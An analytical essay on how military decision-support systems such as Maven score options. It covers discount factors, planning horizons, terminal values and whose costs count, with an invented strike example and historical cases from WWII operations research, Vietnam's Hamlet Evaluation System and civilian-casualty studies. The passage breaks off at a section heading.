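# Time horizons and objectives in military AI: tactical gain, long-term consequences and how to specify them

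## What does a military decision-support system optimise?

A military decision-support system is software that assesses a situation or recommends actions to a person who decides. Decision-support software in general dates from the 1970s, when programmers built it by hand from intricate decision trees. Developers have since moved towards training it on data, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of artificial intelligence. Current products find vehicles in satellite images, match weapons to targets, plan resupply and draft operational plans. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) excludes software that guides a missile in its last seconds or controls a swarm of drones, because decision support requires a person who uses the output to make a decision.

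Any system that ranks options needs a rule for scoring outcomes, which engineers call an objective function. In the textbook case, the software estimates how likely each outcome is under each action, multiplies each outcome's score by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and ranks the action with the highest total first. People have to supply this rule. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook Wood and colleagues cite, describe AI as building agents that do the right thing, as defined by the objective people give them. Wood and colleagues find this too loose, since a toaster also does the right thing when it browns bread, but the definition they prefer also refers to "human-defined objectives".

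The choice of rule is hard for an armed force because tactical results arrive long before political ones. Military writers distinguish the tactical level of single engagements from the operational level of the campaigns that link them and the strategic level of the political aims they serve. An engagement usually yields a countable result within minutes or hours. Political aims take months or years to succeed or fail, and by then many other causes have affected the outcome. A measure of tactical results is therefore easy to write, but it may miss the purpose of the war. Measuring political results would capture that purpose but may be impossible to do.

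### The militia commander: an invented case

Suppose a state has sent troops to help a neighbouring government fight a militia. Surveillance finds one of the militia's commanders in a house near the market of a town that the government only loosely controls. He organises the bombings on the supply road and will probably move on by morning. The officer in charge can strike the house tonight or keep watching, and a decision-support system must recommend one of these options.

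A strike would probably stop the bombings for some weeks. It might also kill people in the houses next door, end the talks the town's elders have opened with the government, and put a younger, more violent man in charge of the militia. Soldiers from an allied country patrol the same streets and would face an angry crowd the next day.

If the system's score counts militia commanders killed, that count is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the state's actual goal, which is a safe town that stays with the government. The collapse of the talks would then be a strategic externality, an effect on the wider conflict, on politics or on third parties that the action's measure of success leaves out. Revenge attacks on the capital would be another strategic externality, and also escalation, an increase in the intensity or extent of a conflict.

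The officer also has the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. A superior writes it so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan fails. Here the intent might be to keep the supply road open and the town on the government's side until the election. An officer would understand from this that the operation has failed if the militia leader is dead but the town is hostile. Software needs the intent in another form, which depends on how the software works.

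### Where the objective sits

Some systems detect and classify targets. Their developers show a neural network many labelled images and adjust it to reduce a training loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The formula does not include the consequences of an error, so an error on a school adds as much to the loss as an equally confident error on a truck, unless the developers weight the two differently.

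A second choice comes after training, when somebody sets the minimum confidence for drawing a box around an object on the operator's screen. A low setting produces more false alarms and a high one more misses, so whoever chooses it is judging which mistake is worse. In the invented town, a detector helps to establish whether the man in the courtyard is the commander. Its score does not reflect whether killing him is wise or what would happen afterwards.

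Other systems search for plans, or learn them, in a simulator. A search program tries sequences of moves in a model of the battle and scores the outcome of each. A reinforcement learning program plays the simulated battle repeatedly and learns how to act from a score called the reward. For both kinds of program, the designers have to specify in numbers how much the future matters. They set a time horizon, which is how far ahead consequences count in the score. They may also set a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a consequence is multiplied for each step into the future. With a factor of 0.9, a consequence ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight.

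People with access to such a planner can therefore inspect its objective, but that objective can only cover what the simulator models. If the model of the town contains no elders, the reward can't account for their walking out of the talks. Armed forces have long used campaign models, which combine physics with statistical inference to predict how a campaign will go. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few adequately validated tactical or operational models outside pure physics. Their evidence on learned planners is thin. NATO's science and technology office set up a team to investigate reinforcement learning for decision support, and the French company Thales markets Anticipe, a tool that combines a wargame with machine learning. Neither example establishes that any force relies on a learned planner in the field, and neither comes with a published reward.

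Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draft courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further towards answers that people or other models have judged better. When an officer asks for a plan, the model's objective is in effect the prompt plus whatever preferences it learned in the second stage, and neither is a number anyone can inspect. The model has no stated time horizon, and how much weight its plan gives to consequences a year away depends on the wording of the request and on what the model learned in training.

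*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which teams used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. In a game about the Pacific, one team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players found this out half an hour into play, and even then one of them objected that the machine had approved it. In the other exercise, students wrote a US policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan's answers did not mention it either. Its first recommendation was also far more aggressive than the policy the students settled on.

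Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, comes from two classroom games with one 2024 model and is too limited to support that conclusion. It better supports a narrower claim, that a consideration missing from the prompt may well be missing from the plan, with no warning to the user. For example, an officer who asks Donovan's successor how to remove the militia commander may receive a good plan for doing so that leaves out the consequences of his removal.

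### How far ahead, and for whom

"Strategic" is not another word for "long-term", because a longer horizon would bring only some of the neglected effects into the score. A designer can set how far ahead effects count (the horizon) separately from whose effects count (the scope).

| Who is affected | Within days | After months or years |
|---|---|---|
| The intervening state | Bombings on its supply road stop | The neighbouring government grants it a permanent base, or refuses |
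| Allies and townspeople | A crowd attacks the allied patrol; people next door to the house die | The town turns to the militia |

A system that counts only the intervening state's own losses over the next week covers only the top left cell of the table. If its designers extend the horizon to five years, it also includes the military base, because the base is a national gain. It still leaves out the attack on the allied patrol, even though that happens the next morning. A discount factor changes how much weight the system gives to different times (the columns), but not to different parties (the rows).

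Probasco and colleagues use "scope" to mean the set of tasks for which a system is fit, so users of a tool with a "well-defined scope" know what not to use it for. Below, "scope" always means whose effects count.

### What fielded systems do

The best-documented fielded system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme that applied machine learning to drone footage. By March 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in a region or field of activity) was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran. NATO and Ukraine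 also use it. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland joined them in November. Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir* puts the Polish contract at about $300 million over five years.

Maven combines several kinds of software behind one map. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute that drew on demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, took in data from 179 sources. Detection software searches the video and satellite feeds and draws a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects one, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI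 as a core military system* calls this algorithm the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" and says it also proposes munitions. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the effects through the same sensors.

Time, distance and fuel all describe the strike. If the officer in the invented town used Maven as the demonstrations show it, the officer would be choosing an aircraft after the decision to kill the commander. The public accounts do not specify how the recommender weighs its criteria, or whether it learned its ranking from data or follows a formula an engineer wrote. It may be closer to an ordinary scoring rule than to a learned planner.

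Maven also contains language models. CSIS lists assistants that answer questions about documents and data, and a tool that lets users build their own functions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency for satellite intelligence, has said that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Until 2026 the underlying model was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon then demanded a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. When CSIS wrote, nobody had announced which model would replace it in Maven. A language model's objective includes preferences from its training, so replacing the model changes the objective even if every prompt stays the same.

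Another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, lets operators define a small part of the objective. It merges satellite, radar and other feeds, and Palantir claims that it notifies operators when conditions they have set are met. Wood and colleagues, who describe the product, caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it.

These sources do not describe any of these systems as having an explicit strategic objective, meaning a score for political outcomes or for the course of the war. Three details come close. The Pentagon wants Maven to help link sensors and headquarters at the tactical, operational and strategic levels, but its stated purpose there is to give a clearer picture of the situation, not to rank options. Palantir's documents list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities, but CSIS does not explain how that function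 scores a plan. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that his job was "no longer just the tactical use cases". Harper reports that he meant supply chains and procurement for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. That horizon is much longer, but the scope is much the same, because the effects considered are those on American stocks and supplies.

For now, strategy seems to enter targeting through people. Defense One (2026), following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes targeting in six steps. A commander asks for options; intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike; a specialist matches targets to munitions; a lawyer advises on the consequences; a planning directorate turns the database into a war plan; and an operations staff issues orders to units. Maven compresses some of these steps.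 In the invented case, the commander, the lawyer or the planners would have to bring up the elders' talks, because no known part of the software would flag them.

### What is not public

The Pentagon declined to answer questions about the use of Maven, citing operational security, and Palantir referred the same questions back to the Pentagon, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A former senior defence official told the outlet that Stanley's public demonstration in March did not show everything Maven does. Wood and colleagues admit that anyone who writes about such systems has to make educated guesses. A classified module could therefore have a strategic objective that does not appear in the open literature.

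Four pieces of information would mostly establish what the system optimises, but none is public: the recommender's criteria and their weights, the detectors' confidence settings, the language models' standing instructions, and the planning function's scoring rule, if it has one.

There is some reason to doubt that these systems contain a detailed but undisclosed score for strategic outcomes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied decision-support uses beyond targeting and found that much of the necessary data was held only by individual units, often in slides or in spreadsheets they had designed themselves. A force that has trouble digitising its own records would have more trouble measuring the attitudes of a town's residents.

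## How does the time horizon change the advice?

A planner that adds up consequences over time needs a rule for comparing a gain tonight with a loss next year. The usual rule in reinforcement learning is the discounted sum of rewards. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) the discount factor, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives mathematical reasons for the rule. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the total stays finite even when the task never ends, and the standard planning algorithms have strong guarantees of converging on an answer. These reasons are computational and don't help decide how much a government should care about next year.

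As a rule of thumb, the effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps for a γ of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Later steps still count, and at 0.9 they carry about 35 per cent of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that contains all but a chosen small fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the horizon is 29 steps at 0.9 and 299 at 0.99.

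The effective horizon depends on the length of a step as well as on γ. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026), a paper on engine control, sets γ to 1 minus the step length divided by the desired horizon. By that formula, a planner with a 36-month horizon needs a γ of about 0.972 if it decides monthly and about 0.9991 if it decides daily. An engineer who copied a γ of 0.99 from a monthly planner into a daily one would shorten the effective horizon from about eight years to about three months. According to the paper, long horizons also make learning harder because credit for each result must be divided among more actions.

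### The strike in numbers

The strike on the militia commander can now have a score. Suppose that killing him is worth +10 at once, because the bombings stop, and that the town's anger then costs 0.5 a month for 36 months, starting next month. Waiting scores 0. The value of the strike is

10 − 0.5 × (γ + γ² + … + γ³⁶)

With a monthly γ of 0.90, discounting reduces the harm from 18 to 4.4, so the strike has a net value of about +5.6. With a γ of 0.99, the discounted harm is 15.0 and the net value is about −5.0. The sign changes near 0.965, where a harm one year away counts for about 65 per cent as much as the same harm today. Two officers who agree on every fact about the town could therefore get opposite recommendations from two copies of the same software if the copies use different values of γ.

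Designers can also leave out discounting and count only the effects that occur before a cut-off date. The strike's net value is +4 with a 12-month cut-off, zero with a 20-month cut-off and −8 with a 36-month cut-off.

A third kind of objective, the long-run average reward, cannot distinguish between striking and waiting here, although it sounds more far-sighted than the other two. Over an endless future, a single gain of 10 and a loss of 18 spread over three years both average to zero, so the two choices tie. If the town's anger never faded, waiting would score 0.5 a month higher, however large the initial gain from striking.

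In this example a longer horizon favours waiting because the benefit comes first and the costs follow. With other sequences, the choice can change twice as the horizon lengthens. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and is zero when γ is 0 or 1. The program takes the right branch when γ is in the middle range and the left branch when γ is very low or very high. A designer who tried only a very low and a very high setting would see the same choice both times and might wrongly conclude that γ made no difference.

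*General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that no value of γ below 1 works for every problem, because any effective horizon is too short for some task. However, the largest workable γ is not always the best choice. A planner whose model is based on little data can lose less with a shorter horizon, a trade-off that *POMRL* (2022) analyses.

### Costs that fall on someone else

If the loss of 0.5 a month falls on the townspeople and the allied patrols, and the objective counts only the intervening state's own losses, the formula leaves that loss out and changing γ has no effect.

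| Rule | Strike's value if the objective counts the cost | Strike's value if it omits the people who bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly γ of 0.90 | +5.6 | +10 |
| Monthly γ of 0.99 | −5.0 | +10 |
| 12-month cut-off | +4 | +10 |
| 36-month cut-off | −8 | +10 |

Designers might compromise and count other people's losses at a fraction of their own state's. At a γ of 0.99, the strike still comes out ahead until that fraction reaches about two-thirds. At 0.90, it comes out ahead even when everyone's losses count in full. The advice therefore changes only when the horizon is long enough and other people's losses are given enough weight.

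### End effects

A fixed end date also affects when a planner recommends acting. Suppose the commander will stay in the house all year and the score counts only effects up to month 12, with no discounting. A strike today is worth +4, one in month 6 is worth +7, and one in month 12 is worth the full +10 because none of its cost arrives in time to be counted. The best plan is therefore to strike on the last day. If the 12-month window instead moves forward each month, the best date moves with it, and the planner keeps postponing the strike indefinitely.

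The discounted sum avoids this second problem. With a constant γ, the relative weight of two future dates stays the same as they approach, so the best plan today will still be the best next month unless new information arrives. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that other schemes can produce inconsistent plans when they restart the same series of weights at each time step.

Operations researchers call distortions caused by an artificial end date "end effects", and they have measured them in military planning. In *Evaluating End Effects for Linear and Integer Programs Using Infinite-Horizon Linear Programming*, Walker (1995) studied a US Army model used to set how many soldiers to enlist and promote each year. Soldiers on five- and six-year contracts leave at lower rates, so the model's solutions normally include as many long contracts as its constraints allow. In a 20-year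 run, two-year contracts rose from 12 per cent of enlistments in year 18 to 28 per cent in year 19, while five-year contracts fell from 22 per cent to 6. This happened because the model included no later years in which departing soldiers would need replacing. Promotions to sergeant also rose sharply in the final year.

Walker then extended the problem to an infinite horizon, using two approximations that bracket the true optimum, and the jump disappeared. He also solved the extended problem with the enlistment choices fixed to those from a shorter, eight-year run of the original model. This raised the cost to about 2 per cent or more above the optimum, a modest increase in a model where the army's needs stay constant and the army bears all the costs.

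Equipment planners see the same pattern. Brown, Dell and Newman (2004), in *Optimizing Military Capital Planning*, warn of "outrageous behavior at the end of the planning horizon". In one US Navy model covering 25 years of ship and aircraft purchases, ships had to retire near the end of the period with no replacements planned. A common remedy is to run the model for more years than the planners intend to report and discard the extra years. How many extra years are needed is an open question in both theory and practice.

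Their use of discounting is more troubling as a precedent. They apply what they call a "model-mischief discount rate", which discounts the penalties for bad events more steeply than ordinary costs, so that the model pushes unavoidable trouble as far into the future as possible. A modest discount also saves computing time. For an Air Force space model, a rate of 2.5 per cent a year cut solution times from about an hour and a half to between six minutes and an hour, and they found no loss of quality. Pushing trouble into the future is defensible in procurement, because planners will revise the plan long before the bad years arrive. But a strike can't be revised after it is carried out, and the town's hostility in year three would be a consequence of it.

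### Ends that are real and ends that are not

Reinforcement learning software distinguishes two ways a training episode can stop. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface, calls them termination and truncation. An episode terminates when the task reaches a state after which no further reward is possible, and it is truncated when time runs out although the task could have continued.

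*Gymnasium* illustrates the difference with a racing car. If the finish line terminates the episode, the car may cross it at a speed that would cause a crash moments later, because the crash lies outside the task. If the finish line only truncates the episode, the program learns to drive as though the race would continue, and gives up a little speed for safety. *rl-triton* (2026), a package for fast training, makes the same distinction by setting the value of future rewards to zero after a termination and using a supplied estimate after a truncation.

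Mistaking a time limit for the real end of a task can change what a program learns. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this in a small grid world with two goals. A program that made this mistake failed to learn the best policy for unlimited time. The paper's remedy was to keep counting the estimated value of later states when the clock stopped.

In a battle simulator, the choice between termination and truncation is partly political. The end of a unit's tour is a truncation, because the town and its elders will still be there the next morning. If a programmer codes it as a termination, the planner gives no value to anything the unit leaves behind.

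### Terminal values

The supplied estimate is a simple kind of terminal value, which is a score for the state of things at the planner's end date. In the strike example, if the town is still angry at the 12-month cut-off, another 24 months of damage lie ahead. Giving that state a terminal value of −12 changes the strike's score from +4 to −8, which matches the 36-month calculation. The method works only if the estimate is accurate enough. A planner who put the remaining damage at less than 4 would still recommend the strike.

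Papayiannis (2022), in *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare*, builds a terminal value into a model of combat. The battle follows a version of Lanchester's equations, in which each side loses strength in proportion to the size of the force firing at it. The commander of the Blue side chooses what share of the force to commit until a time T, when conditions will change, and keeps the rest in reserve. The score is a weighted sum of three terms:

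- Blue's strength compared with Red's at time T;
- Blue's strength compared with a required minimum at time T;
- the strength held out of combat, multiplied by e^(ζT), where ζ (zeta) reflects what the commander expects after T.

Without the last term, which values reserves, Blue's best choice in the model would always be to commit everything. In the equations, each unit of Red strength wears Blue down at the same rate whatever share Blue commits, and a larger share destroys Red faster, so committing more improves both of the other terms. The multiplier on reserves grows with T, the opposite of a discount. If ζ is 0.1 and T is 10, each unit in reserve is multiplied by about 2.7.

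Papayiannis gives no worked numerical results, so the model shows how to write such a term but not how well it performs. The commander must choose ζ and the three weights in advance, and the advice depends heavily on them. The terminal value covers only Blue's own troops, so a planner that should also leave behind a friendly town would need a separate term for the town.

### Deadlines and open-ended campaigns

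A hard deadline suits some military problems. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a commander who fires a fixed number of interceptors at incoming missiles in each round and learns only afterwards which missiles are still flying. The paper compares three objectives: clearing all the missiles as fast as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and wasting as few interceptors as possible before the deadline. A missile that reaches a ship ends the task, so it is reasonable to assign zero value to anything the defence might achieve later.

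The length of the deadline can change the best first salvo. Chen and colleagues prove that with two missiles, one harder to stop, the best first salvo shifts towards the harder one as the deadline gets later, until it gets all but one of the interceptors. Suppose the defender has four interceptors a round, each with a 60 per cent chance of failing against one missile and a 50 per cent chance against the other. To maximise the chance of stopping both missiles within one or two rounds, the defender should split the first salvo evenly. With three rounds, three interceptors should go to the harder missile, although this is only slightly better than an even split, as both succeed about 98.7 per cent of the time.

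A campaign has no such natural end. *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare* (McCarthy, Dahan and White, 2024) models it as a game of unlimited length between two forces that fight over objectives such as airports, a canal and a capital city. The defender incurs a loss at every stage for each objective in enemy hands, and later losses are discounted. The case study has 22 objectives and a discount factor of 0.9, and it compares a start where the invader holds ten objectives with one where it holds seven. The three extra objectives add 0.8 to the defender's loss at each stage. If the invader kept them for ever and nothing else changed, the discounted loss would be 8, but the computed difference between the two starts was 10.44. The difference is larger because holding a mountain pass or a stretch of water makes other objectives easier to take. A planner that scored only the current stage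 would miss most of the value of holding those three objectives.

McCarthy and colleagues also interpret 1−γ as the chance that the war ends after each stage, so a γ of 0.9 implies a war of ten stages on average. They use a lower γ to account for mounting casualties and fading political will, which their model doesn't represent separately. This saves computation, but an analyst who raised γ to give more weight to later consequences would also be assuming a longer war and political will that fades more slowly.

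The objective is long-term but still territorial. The game is also zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses, and no outcome can be one that both prefer to fighting. In the computed equilibria, every commander attacks or reinforces something at every stage.

### Why a long horizon can favour restraint

Real adversaries usually share an interest in avoiding some outcomes, such as uncontrolled escalation. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states choose whether to hold back or attack. Each scores 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, a state scores higher by attacking, whatever the other side does.

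If the rounds continue indefinitely, each state can threaten to answer a first attack by attacking in every later round. Mutual restraint is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1−γ). Attacking first yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1−γ). Restraint is at least as good when γ is 0.5 or more. If γ is the chance of another round, that means a chance of at least 50%. When γ is 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and attacking first is worth about 5.7. When γ is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and attacking first is worth 14.

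The threshold of 0.5 depends on these payoffs and on several assumptions:

- **No known last round.** If both sides know when the game ends, neither can be punished for attacking in the final round, so both attack. The round before it then has no restraint left to protect, and the argument runs back to the start. This is an end effect that removes cooperation altogether.
- **No decisive first blow.** If the lone attacker gets 10 instead of 5, the threshold rises to about 0.78. If a surprise attack can eliminate the victim, no retaliation follows and the threat is empty.
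- **Accurate information.** Suppose that in each round there is a 20 per cent chance that a false alarm sets off permanent retaliation. The threshold becomes 0.625, and the peace will eventually collapse by accident.
- **Patience on both sides.** A state with a γ of 0.9 gains nothing from restraint if its opponent's γ is 0.3, because the opponent will attack anyway.

Permanent war is also a stable outcome at every value of γ, since neither side can do better by holding back alone. A long horizon makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

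For a system that learns in a simulator, the opponent's behaviour matters as much as the discount factor. If the simulated enemy is a script that always holds back, even when attacked, then at a γ of 0.9 attacking every round is worth 50 and restraint is worth 30. Raising γ to 0.99 widens that gap from 20 to 200, so a designer who raised it to teach patience would instead strengthen the incentive to attack.

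## What is gained and lost by optimising for tactical success?

A designer who doubts that anyone can set the discount factor, the terminal value and the simulated enemy correctly can choose a simpler design, in which the system scores each engagement by its immediate result and people handle the rest of the war.

Optimising for tactical success has advantages. An engagement gives a quick, countable result, so an analyst can attribute that result to a particular action. Somebody who wasn't there can check the claim against photographs and logs. A force can also repeat the action, vary one detail and compare the results.

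Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*, a short history of operations research in the Second World War, describes one such tactical gain. Britain's Coastal Command set its air-dropped depth charges to explode 100 feet down, because a typical submarine had been out of sight for about 50 seconds when the aircraft attacked and dived at two feet a second. Only about 1 per cent of attacks destroyed the submarine. Analysts worked out that submarines which had dived early had also turned away, so the charges missed them. In 40 per cent of attacks, the submarine was still at or near the surface, far above the explosion. The command reset the charges to 25 feet and stopped attacking submarines that had been out of sight for more than 30 seconds. The kill rate per attack rose sevenfold, partly because crews were skipping hopeless attacks and partly because the charges now exploded closer to the submarines.

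Nobody could have tuned a depth setting by its effect on the outcome of the war, because the war was a single example and a system that learns from examples cannot learn much from one. Individual attacks provide many more examples. Suppose a change in tactics cuts the chance of losing a ship in an attack from 25 to 10 per cent. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about a hundred attacks under each tactic give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a busy theatre can supply two hundred attacks in a season.

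### Guns on merchant ships

The figures of 25 and 10 per cent come from a real dispute. Early in the war, enemy aircraft were damaging many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and the authorities put anti-aircraft guns on some of them. The guns were expensive and needed elsewhere, and their crews had little training. The gunners shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks. People argued for nearly a year about whether to keep arming the ships.

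Analysts then noticed that the purpose of a gun on a merchant ship was to save the ship, so they compared losses among ships that fired back and ships that did not. According to Naval Gazing, firing cut the chance of being sunk from 25 to 10 per cent in level bombing attacks, with similar results for dive-bombing. The gunfire spoiled the bombers' aim even when it hit nothing. The analysts had estimated that the guns would more than pay for themselves if they more than halved the risk, and the ships kept them.

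The comparison was not an experiment, so the guns' true effect may have been smaller than it appeared. Ships that did not fire may have been taken by surprise, which would also have helped the bomber. Still, both measures were tactical and available the same day. A longer time horizon would not have corrected the first measure, which counted damage to aircraft when the aim was to protect ships.

Wartime analysts could also include later consequences in a tactical comparison when they could reliably convert results into a common measure, such as ships saved. In late 1942, aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay sank about half a submarine per hundred flights. A submarine on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month and survived about ten months, so destroying one saved about eight ships. Including one more ship saved because patrols delayed other submarines, a hundred flights saved four or five ships.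 The same number of flights saved about three ships when routinely escorting convoys, about one when bombing submarine bases, and about thirty when escorting convoys already under threat. A commander who counted only submarines sunk could not have ranked the escort flights correctly.

The figure of eight ships is effectively a terminal value, though it wasn't called one. It was based on months of records about submarines that all did much the same thing. Nobody has comparable data on how killing militia commanders affects the safety of towns.

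### Sub-optimisation

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, developed a general argument from such cases. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) argued that the usefulness of operations research depends on the choice of criteria, but that analysts usually adopted the first plausible criterion that came to mind. He thought that analysts who calculated correctly with the wrong criterion were answering the wrong question.

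*Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953), a lecture that elaborates Hitch's paper, defines sub-optimisation as a choice among a fairly narrow set of options, made below the top level of an organisation. Every large organisation has to work this way because nobody at the top can compare every option with every other. But a department can improve by its own test while the organisation does worse. For example, a sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense can reduce the firm's profits.

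McKean attributes much of the problem to costs that fall on others. A department seeking the cheapest way to deliver to customers within 48 hours will notice its own bills sooner than the extra freight charges it causes in another department. He compares this with a factory that burns soft coal and leaves its neighbours to pay the laundry and doctor's bills. The military equivalent is a strategic externality, such as the angry crowd that the allied patrol would meet in the invented town. McKean proposes that the lower level use the test that top executives would use if they had to make the decision themselves.

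Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, applied the argument to anti-submarine screens, the formations of warships that protect a convoy. An analyst might judge a screen by its chance of keeping submarines out. Hitch pointed out that a navy could minimise penetrations by keeping all its ships in harbour. If that is ruled out, the best answer by this measure is a very dense screen, which means few screens and perhaps too few convoys to move the cargo across the Atlantic. The test for a screen had to be consistent with the higher aim of keeping war shipping flowing.

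He therefore warned against trusting any criterion that needs one constraint after another to stop it giving absurd results. The designers of a targeting system scored by commanders killed might forbid strikes near schools, then strikes during talks, then strikes on streets that allies patrol. Each rule may be sensible, but the growing list is a sign that the count was a poor objective.

Hitch insisted that analysts must cut problems down to a workable size rather than turn each one into a question of grand strategy. He thought they could reach valid conclusions if they chose criteria consistent with higher aims. McKean gives an example of how this is easier for some decisions than others. Soldiers who buy their clothes from an allowance will look after them much as the Defense Department would wish, but soldiers who had to buy rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance might make choices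 the department would not want. By the same reasoning, software can probably use time and fuel to choose which aircraft flies a mission, as Maven's recommender seems to do, but criteria that narrow are less suitable for choosing whom to kill.

### Body counts and hamlet scores

Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller in 1961. The department was enthusiastic about measurement, but progress in the Vietnam War was hard to measure because there was no front line to track. The American command relied heavily on the body count, the reported number of enemy dead, reasoning that the communists would give up once they were losing men faster than they could replace them.

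Officers had reason to report high body counts, since their careers could depend on them. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the army generals who had commanded in Vietnam for *The War Managers* (1977). Roughly six in ten said the counts were often inflated, and hardly any thought the ratio of enemy to friendly dead was a valid measure of progress. A more serious problem was that even an accurate count would not have shown whether a village would obey the government after the troops left.

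The Hamlet Evaluation System was meant to measure something closer to that. American advisers answered a long questionnaire about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. For the security rating, a computer combined the answers into a number from 1 to 5, rounded it to the nearest whole number and converted it to a grade from E to A. Military planners based their decisions about where to bomb partly on these grades, and worse grades led to more bombing.

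Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin saw that the rounding had created something close to an experiment. Hamlets with scores of 2.49 and 2.51 were practically identical, but the first was rounded to 2 and the second to 3. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), they reconstructed the unrounded scores and compared hamlets on either side of the thresholds. Those just below received more air strikes, so any later difference between the two groups can reasonably be attributed to the bombing.

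The bombing strengthened the communists and weakened non-communist civic life. Going from no strikes to the average number in the sample raised the probability that a village had a communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, against an average of 38 per cent. It raised the probability that the communists' political organisation was active by 25 points, and the probability of an attack on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points. These effects then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

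Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The US Army ran one region and relied more on firepower, while the Marines ran the other and put more effort into winning over villagers. Hamlets on the Army's side suffered more attacks, and their residents viewed the Americans less favourably. This comparison is weaker than the other, because the two services may have differed in further ways.

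The threshold results apply only to hamlets near a threshold, and several of the outcomes come from advisers' questionnaires like those behind the scores. Even so, these results are the closest thing in the record to a test of an algorithm's effect on targeting. The score was a broad measure of security rather than a crude tactical count, and it may have been fairly accurate. The harm came from the rule linking low scores to air strikes, which nobody had tested against the next quarter's scores.

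### Civilian deaths and later attacks

Research on Iraq and Afghanistan gives an idea of how long such harm takes to appear. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), by Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro, compared Afghan districts where international forces had killed or injured civilians with districts where they had not, matching districts with similar past trends in violence. A typical incident that harmed civilians led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the following six weeks. The effect built up over time, with no sign of an immediate jump, and the paper attributes it to revenge. The paper found no similar reaction in Iraq.

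With different data and a finer comparison, *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) did find a link between civilian deaths and later insurgent attacks in Iraq. It uses records of violence across the country from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks in a district rose in the period after coalition forces killed civilians there, and fell after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro argue that civilians punish whichever side has hurt them by withholding information from it or giving information to its opponent. The reaction depended on local politics. Attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians in Sunni areas, where insurgents were most popular, and did not rise after coalition forces killed civilians in mixed areas.

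These studies rest on observed differences between places, and commanders may have used more force where they expected trouble. The studies reduce this problem by comparing changes within districts or matching on past trends, but they cannot eliminate it. If the estimates are roughly right, part of the political damage from a strike shows up within weeks, as attacks that the same army already counts. An objective that covered the six weeks after each strike, rather than the hour after it, would include that part without requiring a forecast of the country's politics.

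### When tactical success pays

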